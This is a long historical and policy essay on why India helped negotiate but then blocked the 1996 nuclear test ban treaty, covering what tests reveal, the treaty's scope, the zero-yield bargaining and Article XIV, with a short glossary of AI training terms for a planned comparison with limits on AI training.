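# India's 1996 rejection of the nuclear test ban, and whether limits on AI training would also freeze a gap

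## Nuclear tests, the 1996 treaty and the complaint about a frozen gap

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their size or purpose. India helped negotiate it but refused to sign. The treaty does not restrict other weapons research, so India argued that states with long test records could keep improving their weapons through simulation and laboratory work, while a newcomer without such a record could not. Mistry (1998) recounts in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* that India wanted the ban to cover laboratory and subcritical testing as well. India also objected on grounds of disarmament, national security and sovereignty, and those objections do not depend on the technical one.

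Thirty years later the treaty is still not binding. It takes effect only once 44 named states have ratified it, all of which had nuclear weapons or reactors when the negotiations ended. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* lists 188 signatures and 179 ratifications as of 24 September 2026. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to the United Nations' *Ending Nuclear Testing*. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States signed but did not ratify, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Most governments still behave as if the ban applied, and only North Korea has exploded a nuclear device this century.

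For most countries the test ban treaty added little to what they had already promised. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China), and its other parties had given up nuclear weapons and tests. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) counted 180 of these other parties and judged that the test ban mainly affects the five. It also affects the threshold states, which are states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that could build nuclear weapons. In 1996 these were India, Pakistan and Israel. The gap India complained about was therefore between the five and a very small group of others.

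### What a test explosion tells a designer

A nuclear test is an experiment. Engineers set off a device, and instruments around it record the reaction in the instant before the blast destroys them. The designers learn whether the device worked and get measurements they can use to check calculations long afterwards.

What there is to learn depends on the kind of weapon. The simplest fission bomb fires one piece of uranium into another, or squeezes a plutonium core with chemical explosives, to start a runaway chain reaction. A boosted weapon adds a little fusion fuel to the core, and neutrons from the fusion split more of the plutonium. A two-stage, or thermonuclear, weapon uses the energy of a fission explosion to ignite a separate stage containing fusion fuel.

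A country tests its first bomb to find out whether it works. The United States exploded its first device in New Mexico in July 1945 to confirm that squeezing a plutonium core would make it explode. Most later tests helped designers refine their weapons. They wanted warheads small and light enough to fit on missiles, and only a test at or near full power could show how much material they could remove before the explosion fizzled. Tests could also show whether a warhead was safe in an accident and how weapons affected ships and equipment.

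Ageing is a different problem, because the materials in a warhead change over the decades and a factory may no longer be able to make an exact copy of an old part. A state that cannot test has to rely on inspection, repair and remanufacture. France prepared for this in its last test series, which began in 1995, by validating a "robust" warhead concept for later use, since it could not guarantee identical replacements without testing. Tests done to deal with ageing can account for only a small share of all past tests, since the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* attributes the overwhelming majority to developing weapons and studying their effects.

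A country can build a first-generation bomb without a nuclear test. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a technical assessment for American policymakers, found that a state with a modest industrial base and no test experience "could confidently build and deploy" an unboosted, single-stage weapon if it had enough fissile material. A simple design leaves wide margins for error, and its makers can test the chemical explosives separately, but the resulting bomb is bulky and inefficient. The United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design, and South Africa acquired nuclear weapons by 1982 with no publicly known test. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the United Nations page's claim that the treaty makes it "almost impossible" for a country to develop nuclear weapons for the first time. The scarcity of fissile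 material is probably a bigger obstacle than the limits on testing, and the National Research Council rated it at least as great.

Advanced designs are harder to develop without nuclear tests. Boosting works only if the core reaches the right conditions before it blows apart, and only a nuclear explosion produces those conditions. In a two-stage weapon, the second stage depends on the first, so a modest shortfall in the first can eliminate most of the yield. The National Research Council concluded that newcomers could have no confidence in a modern two-stage weapon without tests of several kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Similarly, it concluded that Russia and China would need several such tests to develop a new type of strategic weapon outside the range of what they had already tested.

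The same committee compared what states with more and less testing experience could learn from each size of test, but warned that any such comparison oversimplifies. With no nuclear yield, a novice can develop a simple, bulky bomb, and an experienced state can also gain limited insight into boosted designs. Tests below one ton, which would probably go undetected, give a novice practice in weapons physics and let an experienced state work on problems in its stockpile and check its design programs. Above ten kilotons, both could fully test thermonuclear weapons, though the novice could do so only "eventually".

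Small experiments thus favour states that know what to look for, while large ones may well be worth more to states that have done few of them. The committee thought less experienced states were the most likely to decide that even a single multi-kiloton test would strengthen confidence in their weapons. On this evidence, a ban that removes large experiments but keeps the smallest is harder on inexperienced states, although the "limited insight" from small experiments is a much weaker advantage than freedom to improve weapons.

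### Who had tested by 1996

Six states had carried out just over 2,000 nuclear tests between them when the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. The counts below come from the Arms Control Association and exclude India's later tests.

| State | First test | Last test before the treaty opened | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | September 1992 | 1,030 |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | October 1990 | 715 |
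| France | February 1960 | January 1996 | 210 |
| United Kingdom | October 1952 | November 1991 | 45 |
| China | October 1964 | July 1996 | 45 |
| India | May 1974 | May 1974 | 1 |

Other tallies differ only for the United States. The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which draws on the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, lists 1,032 American explosions. Its three for 1945 include the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which the Arms Control Association does not count. The US Department of Energy now uses 1,054 because it includes 24 joint tests with Britain. Israel has no confirmed test, but strong evidence suggests it was responsible for a suspected explosion in 1979.

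The United States and the Soviet Union account for about 85 per cent of the total, but the number of tests is a poor measure of knowledge. Britain knew more than its 45 tests suggest, because from 1962 it tested jointly with the Americans in Nevada. China exploded a thermonuclear device in 1967, on its sixth test, which shows that a state can advance far with few tests. France and China also tested shortly before the treaty. France set off six devices in 1995 and 1996 and China four, the last of them eight weeks before the signing ceremony. India had set off only one, 22 years earlier.

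### What the treaty bans and what it leaves legal

Article I of the 1996 treaty forbids member states to set off a "nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). They must also prevent such explosions anywhere under their control, and must not encourage or take part in anyone else's. The words "any other" cover explosions for civilian purposes, which China had tried to keep legal during the negotiations. They would also cover a repeat of India's 1974 test, which India had declared peaceful.

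The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. American negotiators thought a technical definition unnecessary and likely to cause trouble. The five nuclear-weapon states instead agreed on a shared understanding, zero yield, under which no test may produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. This is stricter than earlier practice, because it forbids experiments like the 46 "hydronuclear" ones the United States ran during a testing moratorium from 1958 to 1961. Those experiments released less nuclear energy than a pound of explosive, and President Eisenhower did not count them as weapon tests.

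The US State Department's analysis, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Article I* reproduces, stresses that the treaty prohibits only explosions and still allows other activities that release nuclear energy. Four of the permitted methods matter most for India's complaint.

- A subcritical experiment shocks plutonium or uranium with chemical explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, the American ones study how plutonium behaves under the pressures that explosives generate.
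- A hydrodynamic test sets off the chemical explosives in a weapon assembly that contains no fissile material, so that engineers can watch the implosion by X-ray. (The State Department uses the word more loosely and counts subcritical experiments under it.)
- In laser fusion, lasers heat and compress a millimetre-sized pellet of fuel until some of it fuses. This does release nuclear energy, but the United States has maintained since 1975 that a release inside a vessel that survives it is no explosion.
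- Simulation means computing how a weapon would behave, from physical theory and measured data. Its results are only as trustworthy as the evidence available to check them, and the best evidence comes from real explosions.

The United States combines these methods in stockpile stewardship, its programme for maintaining and assessing warheads without test explosions. It also holds that the treaty leaves it free to design, develop and produce nuclear weapons. The treaty does not prohibit preparing for a test. Negotiators rejected a proposal to ban preparations as too hard to define and too costly to verify, and the United States opposed it partly to keep its ability to resume testing.

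This is in tension with the treaty's stated purpose. The preamble, which is not binding, refers to "constraining the development and qualitative improvement of nuclear weapons". The CTBTO's *Text of the Treaty*, a summary by the Vienna body preparing to run the treaty, goes further and describes the aim as preventing upgrades to existing weapons. Only some upgrades need explosions, so a ban on explosions serves that aim only in part, and reading the treaty's text cannot settle India's complaint.

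### How a limit can change a gap

Suppose two states are developing the same technology, and an agreement bans one method of improving it. The gap between them narrows if the lagging state can still use permitted methods to improve faster than the leader, freezes if neither can improve, and widens if the leader improves faster.

People who argue about whether such agreements widen the gap can easily misunderstand each other, because they may be comparing it with different things. If the leader would gain ten units a year and the lagging state six without a limit, but three and one with it, the limit makes the gap grow by two units a year instead of four. The gap is then wider than on the day of signature, as a critic would say, but narrower than it would have been with unrestricted testing, as a defender would say. The complaint is strongest where the lagging state would otherwise have been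 catching up.

Whether a limit narrows a gap or freezes it depends partly on where the limit falls. A state with fissile material can build a simple fission bomb without testing it, so the test ban still allows a newcomer to close the gap between having no bomb and having one. Specialists call this spread to more states horizontal proliferation. But a state cannot rely on a two-stage weapon if it has never tested one, so the ban comes close to freezing the gap between states that have tested such weapons and states that have not. The ban also restrains vertical proliferation, the growth or improvement of existing arsenals, because the leading states cannot go far beyond designs they have already tested.

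The outcome also depends on which substitute methods remain, meaning legal ways of improving a weapon under the limit, and on whether those methods rely on something the leader already has. A state can buy a supercomputer, at least in principle, but not the results of a thousand past explosions. The National Research Council judged that the weapons a state can deploy with confidence under a test ban must stay within the range of designs it has already tested. That range is wide for the United States, whose scientists have built tools for using the old results in new work, but very narrow for a state that has tested only once. If the leaders can make worthwhile improvements within their range, the gap widens, as India said it would.

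However, the National Research Council also observed that cheaper computing and the spread of scientific knowledge keep lowering the technical barriers for newcomers, with or without testing. Newcomers can also get test data through espionage or from an ally. A substitute for testing that only the leader has at first may therefore become available to others, and how long that takes is a factual question that can't be settled from the treaty's wording.

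### Terms for limits on AI

Proposals to limit AI restrict a computation, the training run, instead of an explosion. A training run uses data to set an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP, and a training cap forbids runs above a stated size. Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets per FLOP. If better methods double it, a run of the same size achieves what used to take twice as many operations. Post-training is further training of an existing model, for example by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model according to how well its attempts at a task score. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses when it answers or acts, and a developer can increase it, within limits, to get better results from the same model.

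## How India went from sponsoring a test ban to blocking it, 1954 to 1996

On 1 March 1954 an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific exposed a Japanese trawler to radiation. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, told parliament he wanted a "standstill agreement" on nuclear tests. He hoped to prohibit nuclear weapons altogether, but he was willing to stop "these actual explosions" first, even if an end to production and stockpiling had to wait. Arundhati Ghose reprints his words in *Negotiating the CTBT*. Other governments, churches and scientists soon made similar appeals.

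That is close to what the 1996 treaty offered. Ghose, who led India's delegation in the final year of negotiations, complains that Western critics treat the refusal as a reversal of Nehru's policy, when he had meant the standstill as one step towards eliminating the weapons. She is right about his aim, but in 1996 India would accept a test ban only with a timetable for eliminating the weapons, a condition Nehru had not set.

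### Four decades of support, with reservations

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a ban in 1958 but could not agree on inspections. The United States at first wanted about twenty a year and came down to seven, while the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than three. In August 1963 they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left underground tests legal and so needed no inspectors. India's parliament approved it within a week, and by Mistry's account India was the first country to ratify. India ratified only a year after Chinese forces routed its army.

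The three powers went on testing underground. Ghose writes that India had expected the 1963 treaty to begin reversing the arms race, and that the growing number of underground tests made India wary of partial measures. In January 1996, Indian diplomats cited this experience when they warned that a new ban might simply move testing into the laboratory.

China exploded its first nuclear device in 1964, and four years later India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India's ambassador, Azim Hussein, argued at the United Nations that the treaty put all the obligations on states without nuclear weapons. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi also cited "considerations of national security" in parliament, while promising that India did not intend to make nuclear weapons. From then on, India demanded that everyone disarm while keeping its own ability to arm. During India's war with Pakistan in 1971,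 the United States sent the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* into the Bay of Bengal, which Ghose describes as the first time a state with nuclear weapons put military pressure on independent India.

In these years, Indian diplomats supported a ban on all nuclear explosions except those for peaceful purposes, which they wanted to place under international supervision. When India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974, the government presented the test as research for mining and earth-moving. A leading Indian nuclear scientist said in 1997 that the word "peaceful" had come from the political side.

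India then returned to campaigning. In 1978 Prime Minister Morarji Desai proposed a test ban at the United Nations as part of a programme to run down nuclear stockpiles within ten years. In 1985 India and five other states offered to host verification equipment on their own territory. Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's Action Plan of 1988 again included a test ban and set 2010 as the target date for eliminating nuclear weapons, which ministers reminded the upper house of parliament about in 1995 (Rajya Sabha, 1995). India had therefore been asking for a disarmament timetable for about seventeen years by the time of the test ban negotiations, but it made one a condition of signing only in 1996.

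### What India asked for in 1994

In December 1993 the UN General Assembly adopted its first consensus resolution calling for a comprehensive test ban. India co-sponsored it with the United States and more than a hundred other states. Negotiations opened the following month in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that decides only by consensus, so any member can block a text.

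At that stage the five nuclear-weapon states had not all accepted a complete ban on explosions. Britain and France wanted to allow safety tests in exceptional circumstances, Russia wanted to permit explosions of up to ten tons, and China wanted to exempt peaceful explosions. India's ambassador, Satish Chandra, rejected these proposals and asked for a zero-yield treaty, with no threshold and no exceptions.

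Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria were already seeking to ban subcritical experiments or close the test sites, but India did not join them. In July 1993 India had called for an "effective and verifiable" treaty. That is hard to reconcile with a ban on laboratory work, because inspectors could enforce such a ban only by watching weapons laboratories round the clock. Mistry warns against reading too much into the phrase, since diplomats use it routinely.

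India's other positions in 1994 were just as accommodating. Chandra placed the test ban in the first stage of Rajiv Gandhi's plan and acknowledged the cuts Washington and Moscow were making, but he set no disarmament condition. He thought ratification by the five nuclear powers alone should not be enough to bring the treaty into force, but that waiting for the whole conference would take too long. He wanted to include "certain other countries which are key" from the outset. India was obviously one of those countries, and Mistry infers that it expected to join. As late as April 1995, India, speaking for the non-aligned members of the conference, hoped to finish the treaty that year.

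### The extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In April and May 1995 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty met to decide how long it should last. Indonesia and ten other states proposed renewing it for 25 years at a time, which would have given the non-nuclear states a chance to withhold consent at each renewal. The conference instead extended the treaty indefinitely. In return the nuclear-weapon states accepted principles that included a test ban "no later than 1996" and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, but no date for eliminating them.

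India did not attend, even as an observer, and its foreign policy community misjudged the outcome. One Indian editorial in March had predicted that Washington might settle for a 25-year extension. India's non-aligned partners put up little resistance, and South Africa, which had close ties with India, promoted the compromise. On 15 May, four days after the decision, China exploded a nuclear device, and France soon announced that it would resume testing. On 17 May the Indian government repeated in the Rajya Sabha that it would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its present form.

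India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet the treaty's extension changed its view of the test ban. Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao gave a reason at the non-aligned summit in October. He said the non-nuclear states had given up their bargaining power without obtaining even an "expression of intent" to abolish nuclear weapons, so the test ban and a planned treaty on fissile material were now the opportunity to get one. Mistry's less flattering explanation is that the extension was a diplomatic defeat, and India transferred its old hostility toward the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the test ban. The two accounts are compatible, and both explain why the change came in mid-1995.

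India's position changed gradually. In June 1995 it proposed widening the test ban to cover subcritical experiments. In September it asked for a preamble that would tie the treaty to disarmament, though not yet for a timetable. On 12 December the General Assembly adopted a resolution without a vote, asking the conference to finish as soon as possible in 1996 (United Nations, 1995). Three days later the *New York Times* reported that India was preparing a nuclear test.

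### The refusal and the vote

On 25 January 1996 Ghose set out India's terms in Geneva. According to the United Nations' *Disarmament Conference Hears Further Calls for Rapid Conclusion of Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), she argued that the indefinite extension had legitimised a few states' possession of nuclear weapons, which made it more urgent to agree a legally binding commitment to eliminate them within a specific time. Outlook India's *India Spells Out Its Terms* called the speech unusually forthright compared with earlier official statements. India also submitted three working papers that week, which, according to the Acronym Institute, linked both the preamble and entry into force to a disarmament timetable. India was trying to use entry into force as leverage five months before it objected to other states doing so.

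India held a general election in April and May. The Congress party lost power, the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) governed for less than two weeks, and a minority coalition called the United Front took office on 1 June. On 28 May, the Dutch chairman of the test ban committee, Jaap Ramaker, had circulated a draft treaty.

India rejected that draft on 20 June. According to the United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996), Ghose said that its scope was too narrow, that the nuclear-weapon states had blocked any real disarmament provision, and that neighbouring countries were continuing their weapons programmes "either openly or in a clandestine manner". She said India would not accept restraints on its own capability while others refused to eliminate their weapons, or language affecting its sovereign right to decide whether to join.

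She had in mind a clause in Ramaker's May draft under which the treaty would take effect only after ratification by 37 states, including India, that hosted certain stations in its monitoring network. On 26 June India withdrew its stations, which should have taken it off the list and let the treaty proceed without it. Two days later Ramaker presented a final text with a new list of 44 states, based on nuclear reactors instead of monitoring stations. This list also included India, which had no way to get off it.

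India now moved from declining to sign the treaty to opposing it outright. The foreign minister, Inder Kumar Gujral, described the events of August to parliament (Lok Sabha, *Statement Re: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, 1996). On 16 August the test ban committee reported that it had no consensus on the text. The full conference adopted that report on 20 August, and on 22 August India stopped the conference from sending it to the General Assembly.

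That same day Australia asked the General Assembly to take up an identical text. India protested to the assembly's president that this was the draft on which negotiators in Geneva had failed to agree (United Nations, *Letter dated 9 September 1996 from the Permanent Representative of India*, 1996). Australia's ambassador, Richard Butler, replied in the debate that a state could act on its own view but could not prevent others from acting on theirs. *General Assembly Would Adopt Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, by Provisions of 126-Power Draft Resolution* (United Nations, 1996) reports both sides.

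The assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. Bhutan and Libya joined India in voting against. Cuba, Lebanon, Mauritius, Syria and Tanzania abstained, and 19 members did not vote. Pakistan, Israel and Iran voted in favour, according to the United Nations voting record. India declared that it would "never sign this unequal Treaty, not now, not later".

### Article XIV and the charge of coercion

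Under Article XIV, the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 listed states have ratified it. If it is not in force three years after opening for signature, a majority of the states that have ratified can call a conference, which may decide by consensus on "measures consistent with international law" to speed up ratification.

India objected that the article denied it the right of voluntary consent. It also feared that the word "measures" could cover sanctions. Ghose told the conference that a small number of countries had changed the entry-into-force clause to impose obligations on India, and that this was unprecedented in international law. On 8 August she proposed that any 65 ratifications should bring the treaty into force, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

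The legal side of this complaint is weak. A state that does not ratify a treaty is not bound by it, and Ramaker stated formally that Article XIV placed no obligation on such a state and did not refer to Security Council sanctions. The American secretary of state, Warren Christopher, offered India a written assurance on sanctions. Gujral replied, fairly, that one government's promise could not settle the meaning of a multilateral treaty, though Ramaker's statement partly addressed this objection. If anything, the article gave India power over everyone else, because India could keep the treaty from taking effect. Inter Press Service reported that Ghose herself called the September vote a hollow achievement for this reason.

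Politically, India had better grounds for complaint. It had tried to step aside, and the new list made it responsible for the fate of a treaty that most governments wanted. The sponsors also insisted that nobody could reopen the text, although they had partly accommodated China on inspections in July. Gujral stressed this inconsistency in parliament. His claim that the clause appeared "suddenly" on 28 June is less convincing, because the May draft had already required India's ratification and Ghose had objected to such a requirement on 20 June.

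The Indian press mostly blamed Washington, but the United States had preferred a more flexible rule, as had Japan, Canada and most members of the European Union. Britain, Russia and China insisted on the stricter one, with support from Pakistan and Egypt. Pakistan argued that no state could accept a one-sided restraint while a rival kept the right to test. The United States gave way because it feared that reopening one article would undo agreement on the rest. Several governments that voted for the treaty disliked the stricter rule. Malaysia predicted that giving certain states a veto would keep the treaty inoperative for the foreseeable future, and the treaty has still not entered into force.

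India therefore had different reasons for refusing to sign the treaty and for blocking the text. Its UN ambassador, Prakash Shah, said in September that India would have let the treaty go forward without Article XIV, though it still would not have signed.

### Competing explanations of the refusal

India said it rejected the test ban on principle. Its long record of disarmament proposals supports this, and so does its ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which attracted little notice at the time. Shah mentioned at a press conference after the vote, summarised in the United Nations' *Press Conference Sponsored by India* (1996), that India had ratified the convention the week before. The same weak coalition that rejected the test ban as unequal had therefore just accepted a treaty that bans chemical weapons for every member, with no privileged group. However, giving up chemical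 weapons was a much smaller sacrifice for India and carried far less political risk at home.

India's demand for "time-bound" disarmament was also more flexible than the phrase suggests. In August Ghose said India had not wanted to prescribe a rigid schedule, only a commitment that would lead to negotiations within a reasonable period. The nuclear-weapon states were unwilling to make that commitment. In late June thirteen non-aligned states proposed a preamble calling for talks on a phased programme with agreed time-frames, but Britain, France and the United States rejected it.

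But principle can't fully explain India's rejection. Shah pointed out that almost every non-aligned country in the debate shared India's objections, yet most of them voted for the treaty. Those countries gave up little because they were already parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whereas India would have given up its option to test nuclear weapons.

Security fears are a plausible reason for keeping that option. China had nuclear weapons and had passed nuclear and missile technology to Pakistan, and the Soviet Union, which had once offset Chinese power for India, no longer existed. But India made this argument late. In March 1996 its delegation was still telling the conference that acquiring nuclear weapons was not essential to national security, and by June it was citing national security as a reason to refuse. Mistry doubts that the danger had grown. India and China had agreed in 1993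 to respect the line of control along their disputed border, and China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first. K. Sundarji, a former Indian army chief, argued that even a flawed treaty would serve India's interests because it would hold back the programmes of China and Pakistan. Ghose, however, also points to the whole history of nuclear pressure on states without such weapons, a concern that a border agreement with China does not address.

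On 20 August the American negotiator, Stephen Ledogar, called India "insincere" and said it opposed the ban only to preserve its nuclear option, as the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL (1996) reported. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, accused India of hypocrisy on the same occasion. He said India had turned down Pakistan's regional proposals, saying that only global measures were acceptable, and was now rejecting one, according to the United Nations' *Many Countries, Despite Concerns, Could Accept Draft Test-Ban Treaty, Disarmament Conference Told* (1996).

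India admitted part of Ledogar's charge. Shah told the General Assembly that India's security environment obliged it to maintain the nuclear option. The reported test preparations also support the charge. The government denied them, but Mistry finds that some activity took place around the 1974 site in the Rajasthan desert, and that the threat of sanctions helped stop it from going further. He also suggests that the preparations may have been meant to show voters that the government was standing firm and to show foreign governments that pressure would backfire. India's tests in May 1998 fit Ledogar's reading, though a different government ordered them.

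It is harder to establish whether the talk of disarmament was merely a pretext. In polls of the Indian elite in 1994, 33 per cent wanted an open nuclear arsenal and 57 per cent wanted neither to build one nor to give up the option. Of the 57 per cent, 58 per cent, or about a third of everyone polled, would have given up the option in exchange for a time-bound disarmament agreement. For these people the timetable was a genuine condition. But nobody expected the nuclear-weapon states to accept it, so someone who only wanted to keep the option could have made the same demand.

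Mistry considers domestic politics the most important factor. In 1994 the Congress government had a majority and no election ahead, so it could ignore critics who accused it of bowing to Washington. By late 1995 it was approaching an election. The BJP campaigned in April 1996 on a promise to exercise the nuclear option, and the United Front then governed without a majority of its own. No party defended the treaty. In July and August, the press ran headlines asking whether India could "resist the blackmail" and announcing a "moment of truth" for its independence. Mistry finds a similar pattern in the 1960s, when Nehru, a strong leader, signed the 1963 treaty and his weaker successors moved away from restraint.

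Five episodes are weak evidence for a rule, and other things changed between them, including China's first test. Mistry also doubts that Indian voters, who cared more about the economy, would have punished a government for signing. Politicians may have feared that they would, though, and that fear would have been enough to stop them from signing. The elections help to explain why no government could soften India's position in 1996. They explain its first hardening less well, because India proposed the wider scope in June 1995, almost a year before the vote and only weeks after the extension.

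The evidence best supports a combination of these explanations. India had wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons since the 1960s, but in 1994 it was still prepared to accept a ban on explosions. The 1995 extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty led it to demand more in return, and the elections made it almost impossible for the government to reduce those demands.

### What the change of position says about the technical argument

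Between 1994 and 1996 India went from asking for a zero-yield test ban to rejecting one, partly because the treaty still allowed laboratory methods. Those methods were known before 1995, and other non-aligned states had objected to some of them while India kept silent. India would presumably have objected earlier if it had considered the loophole intolerable in itself, so the technical objection was probably not enough on its own to make India refuse.

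Some of the delay has an innocent explanation. In 1994 the conference was still arguing about whether to allow small explosions, and Mistry reports that India and other states did not want to endanger the talks by raising harder questions. A negotiator had little reason to object to simulation while Russia was still asking for ten-ton tests. But India proposed the wider scope in June 1995, before the dispute over explosions had ended and two months before President Clinton announced American support for zero yield.

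A government with mixed motives can still be right about what weapons laboratories can do without explosions. Other countries shared India's complaint. Mexico would have preferred a ban on all types of testing, and Malaysia criticised the text for leaving other kinds of testing open. Even Akram said the treaty's scope should have been more comprehensive, in the same speech in which he called India a hypocrite.

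## The 1996 argument about technology and the replies to it

The five nuclear-weapon states spent the first part of the negotiations arguing with each other about what they could still do under a ban. From early 1994 they met privately to settle the treaty's scope, or which activities it would prohibit. Rebecca Johnson explains in *Unfinished Business* (2009) that the other delegations held few discussions of scope in 1994 and 1995 because they assumed there was little to say until the five had agreed. Johnson followed the talks in Geneva for a group of British campaigning organisations and later interviewed several of the ambassadors.

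### Five states and five thresholds

Each of the five wanted the treaty to leave something different legal. The table shows their positions in 1994, as Johnson reports them.

| State | Largest explosion it wanted to keep legal | Other exemption it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kilograms | An easy way out of the treaty after ten years |
| United Kingdom | About 45 kilograms | Safety tests in exceptional circumstances |
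| Russia | 10 tons | None formally proposed |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | A safety test every five or ten years |
| China | Perhaps 500 tons, if there had to be a threshold | Explosions for peaceful purposes |

Each figure is the weight of TNT that would release the same energy, and the figures come from reports of closed meetings. China refused to name a number, so its entry is what other delegates thought it would want. The American number came from a safety rule under which a warhead counted as safe if a bullet or a fall had less than a one-in-a-million chance of making it release more nuclear energy than 1.8 kilograms of TNT. American officials treated this amount as zero with a margin for error.

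Of the five nuclear powers, the United States had the longest test record and asked for the smallest explosions. Britain, which could draw on American facilities, asked for the next smallest. China, which had run far fewer tests than Russia or France, probably wanted the largest. These were opening bids, so they are only weak evidence that a state with less data needs bigger explosions to learn anything useful. Early in the talks, China warned that loopholes would help the more technologically advanced nuclear powers keep improving their weapons, and India later made a similar complaint.

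In April 1995, Britain and France stopped seeking an exemption for safety tests. India and Pakistan had replied that if a weapon's safety was in doubt, its owner should eliminate it. China, Russia and the United States also opposed the exemption, because nobody could verify that a state was not using a safety test to improve a design.

In the summer of 1995 the Pentagon pressed for a much higher threshold of 500 tons. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, replied that explosions of 100 to 200 tons were already large enough to study fusion and partly check new boosted designs. On 4 August JASON, a group of senior scientists who work on defence questions for the US government and were advising the Energy Department, published a report that further weakened the Pentagon's case. It concluded that explosions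 below a kiloton would be only marginally useful in keeping the stockpile safe.

France, facing consumer boycotts over its decision to resume testing, accepted a complete ban on 10 August. President Clinton announced American support for zero yield the next day, with six conditions. The first five were a well-funded stockpile stewardship programme, modern weapons laboratories, the ability to resume testing, better monitoring and better intelligence. The sixth was the right to withdraw and test if his officials could no longer certify a critical type of warhead. *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a report from the Acronym Institute, which Johnson co-founded, put the cost of the stewardship plans at $4 billion. It called the plans' subcritical experiments a "pay-off" to the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories for accepting zero yield.

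Britain followed in September 1995 and China in March 1996. Russia was furious at the decision and formally accepted it only in May 1996, with conditions very similar to Clinton's.

Allowing the laboratory work that India objected to was therefore one of the concessions made to get small explosions banned. That matters for judging India's complaint, because the realistic alternative in August 1995 may well have been a treaty that allowed explosions of several hundred tons, or no treaty, rather than a wider ban.

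China pressed longest for the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country with little energy and few minerals per head could not give up a promising technology forever. Most delegations replied that a nuclear device for moving earth is essentially a bomb. China proposed limiting the right to the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, under strict monitoring. India then proposed adding any state that had already carried out a peaceful explosion, which in practice meant India. Johnson interprets India's proposal as a bid for status and a way to embarrass China. The proposal is also hard to reconcile with India's earlier statement that it opposed such explosions. In June 1996 Canada helped China draft a compromise. The treaty bans peaceful explosions, but a review conference may recommend an amendment to allow them if every member agrees.

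### India's case in its own statements

On 27 June 1995 Jaap Ramaker, then chair of the working group on legal questions, called a meeting on scope to bring the other delegations back into the discussion. India proposed banning both nuclear explosions and "any release of nuclear energy" caused by compressing or bringing together the material of a fission or fusion weapon, whatever the method.

This wording went well beyond zero yield and would have banned laser fusion. Mistry takes it to cover subcritical experiments too, since some atoms still split in the compressed plutonium. But it would not have banned computer simulation, which releases no nuclear energy, or implosion tests that contain no fissile material. India's first attempt to close the loophole still allowed one of the methods it later complained about most.

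Australian, British and German diplomats derided the proposal in public. India had adapted it from a text by the Natural Resources Defense Council, and Johnson finds that the changes made it worse. The new wording left room for peaceful explosions, banned fusion research that India wanted to do, and extended a state's duties to places outside its control. India offered to revise the text and asked the sceptics for help. Western delegations and campaign groups preferred to work for zero yield, and none took up the offer.

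India broadened its language over the following year. In October 1995 Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a member of parliament and later prime minister, told a United Nations committee that developing new warheads or refining old ones after a test ban would violate the spirit of the ban. Ghose repeated the point almost word for word in Geneva in January 1996. She also warned against pushing testing into laboratories, as the 1963 treaty had pushed it underground. The United Nations summary of that session still listed scope among the major unresolved issues.

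By the summer, India wanted the word "explosion" removed from the treaty's basic prohibition. Outlook India explained that this would have extended the ban to every kind of nuclear weapon test, including laboratory work and computer simulation. Ghose called the draft a "nuclear weapon test explosion ban treaty" and said it was not comprehensive.

According to the United Nations record, when India announced on 20 June that it would not sign, its ambassador told the conference that the "technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon States" had shaped the draft more than the needs of disarmament had. The bargaining over thresholds partly supports her claim. The final threshold was closest to the one that the United States, which had the most advanced laboratories, had wanted from the start. But it was well below what Russia, France and the Pentagon had asked for. The five nuclear-weapon states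 also spent two years fighting over the treaty, which they would hardly have done if they had designed it simply to suit themselves.

Ramesh Chennithala made a cruder form of the argument in the Indian parliament on 2 August, in a debate recorded in the Lok Sabha's *India's position with regard to Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (1996). He said the treaty would not shut a single weapons laboratory or leave a single skilled scientist idle. He added that the United States had already carried out a thousand tests and that its allies in promoting the treaty had the facilities to continue as they pleased. He called this a trick on the threshold states.

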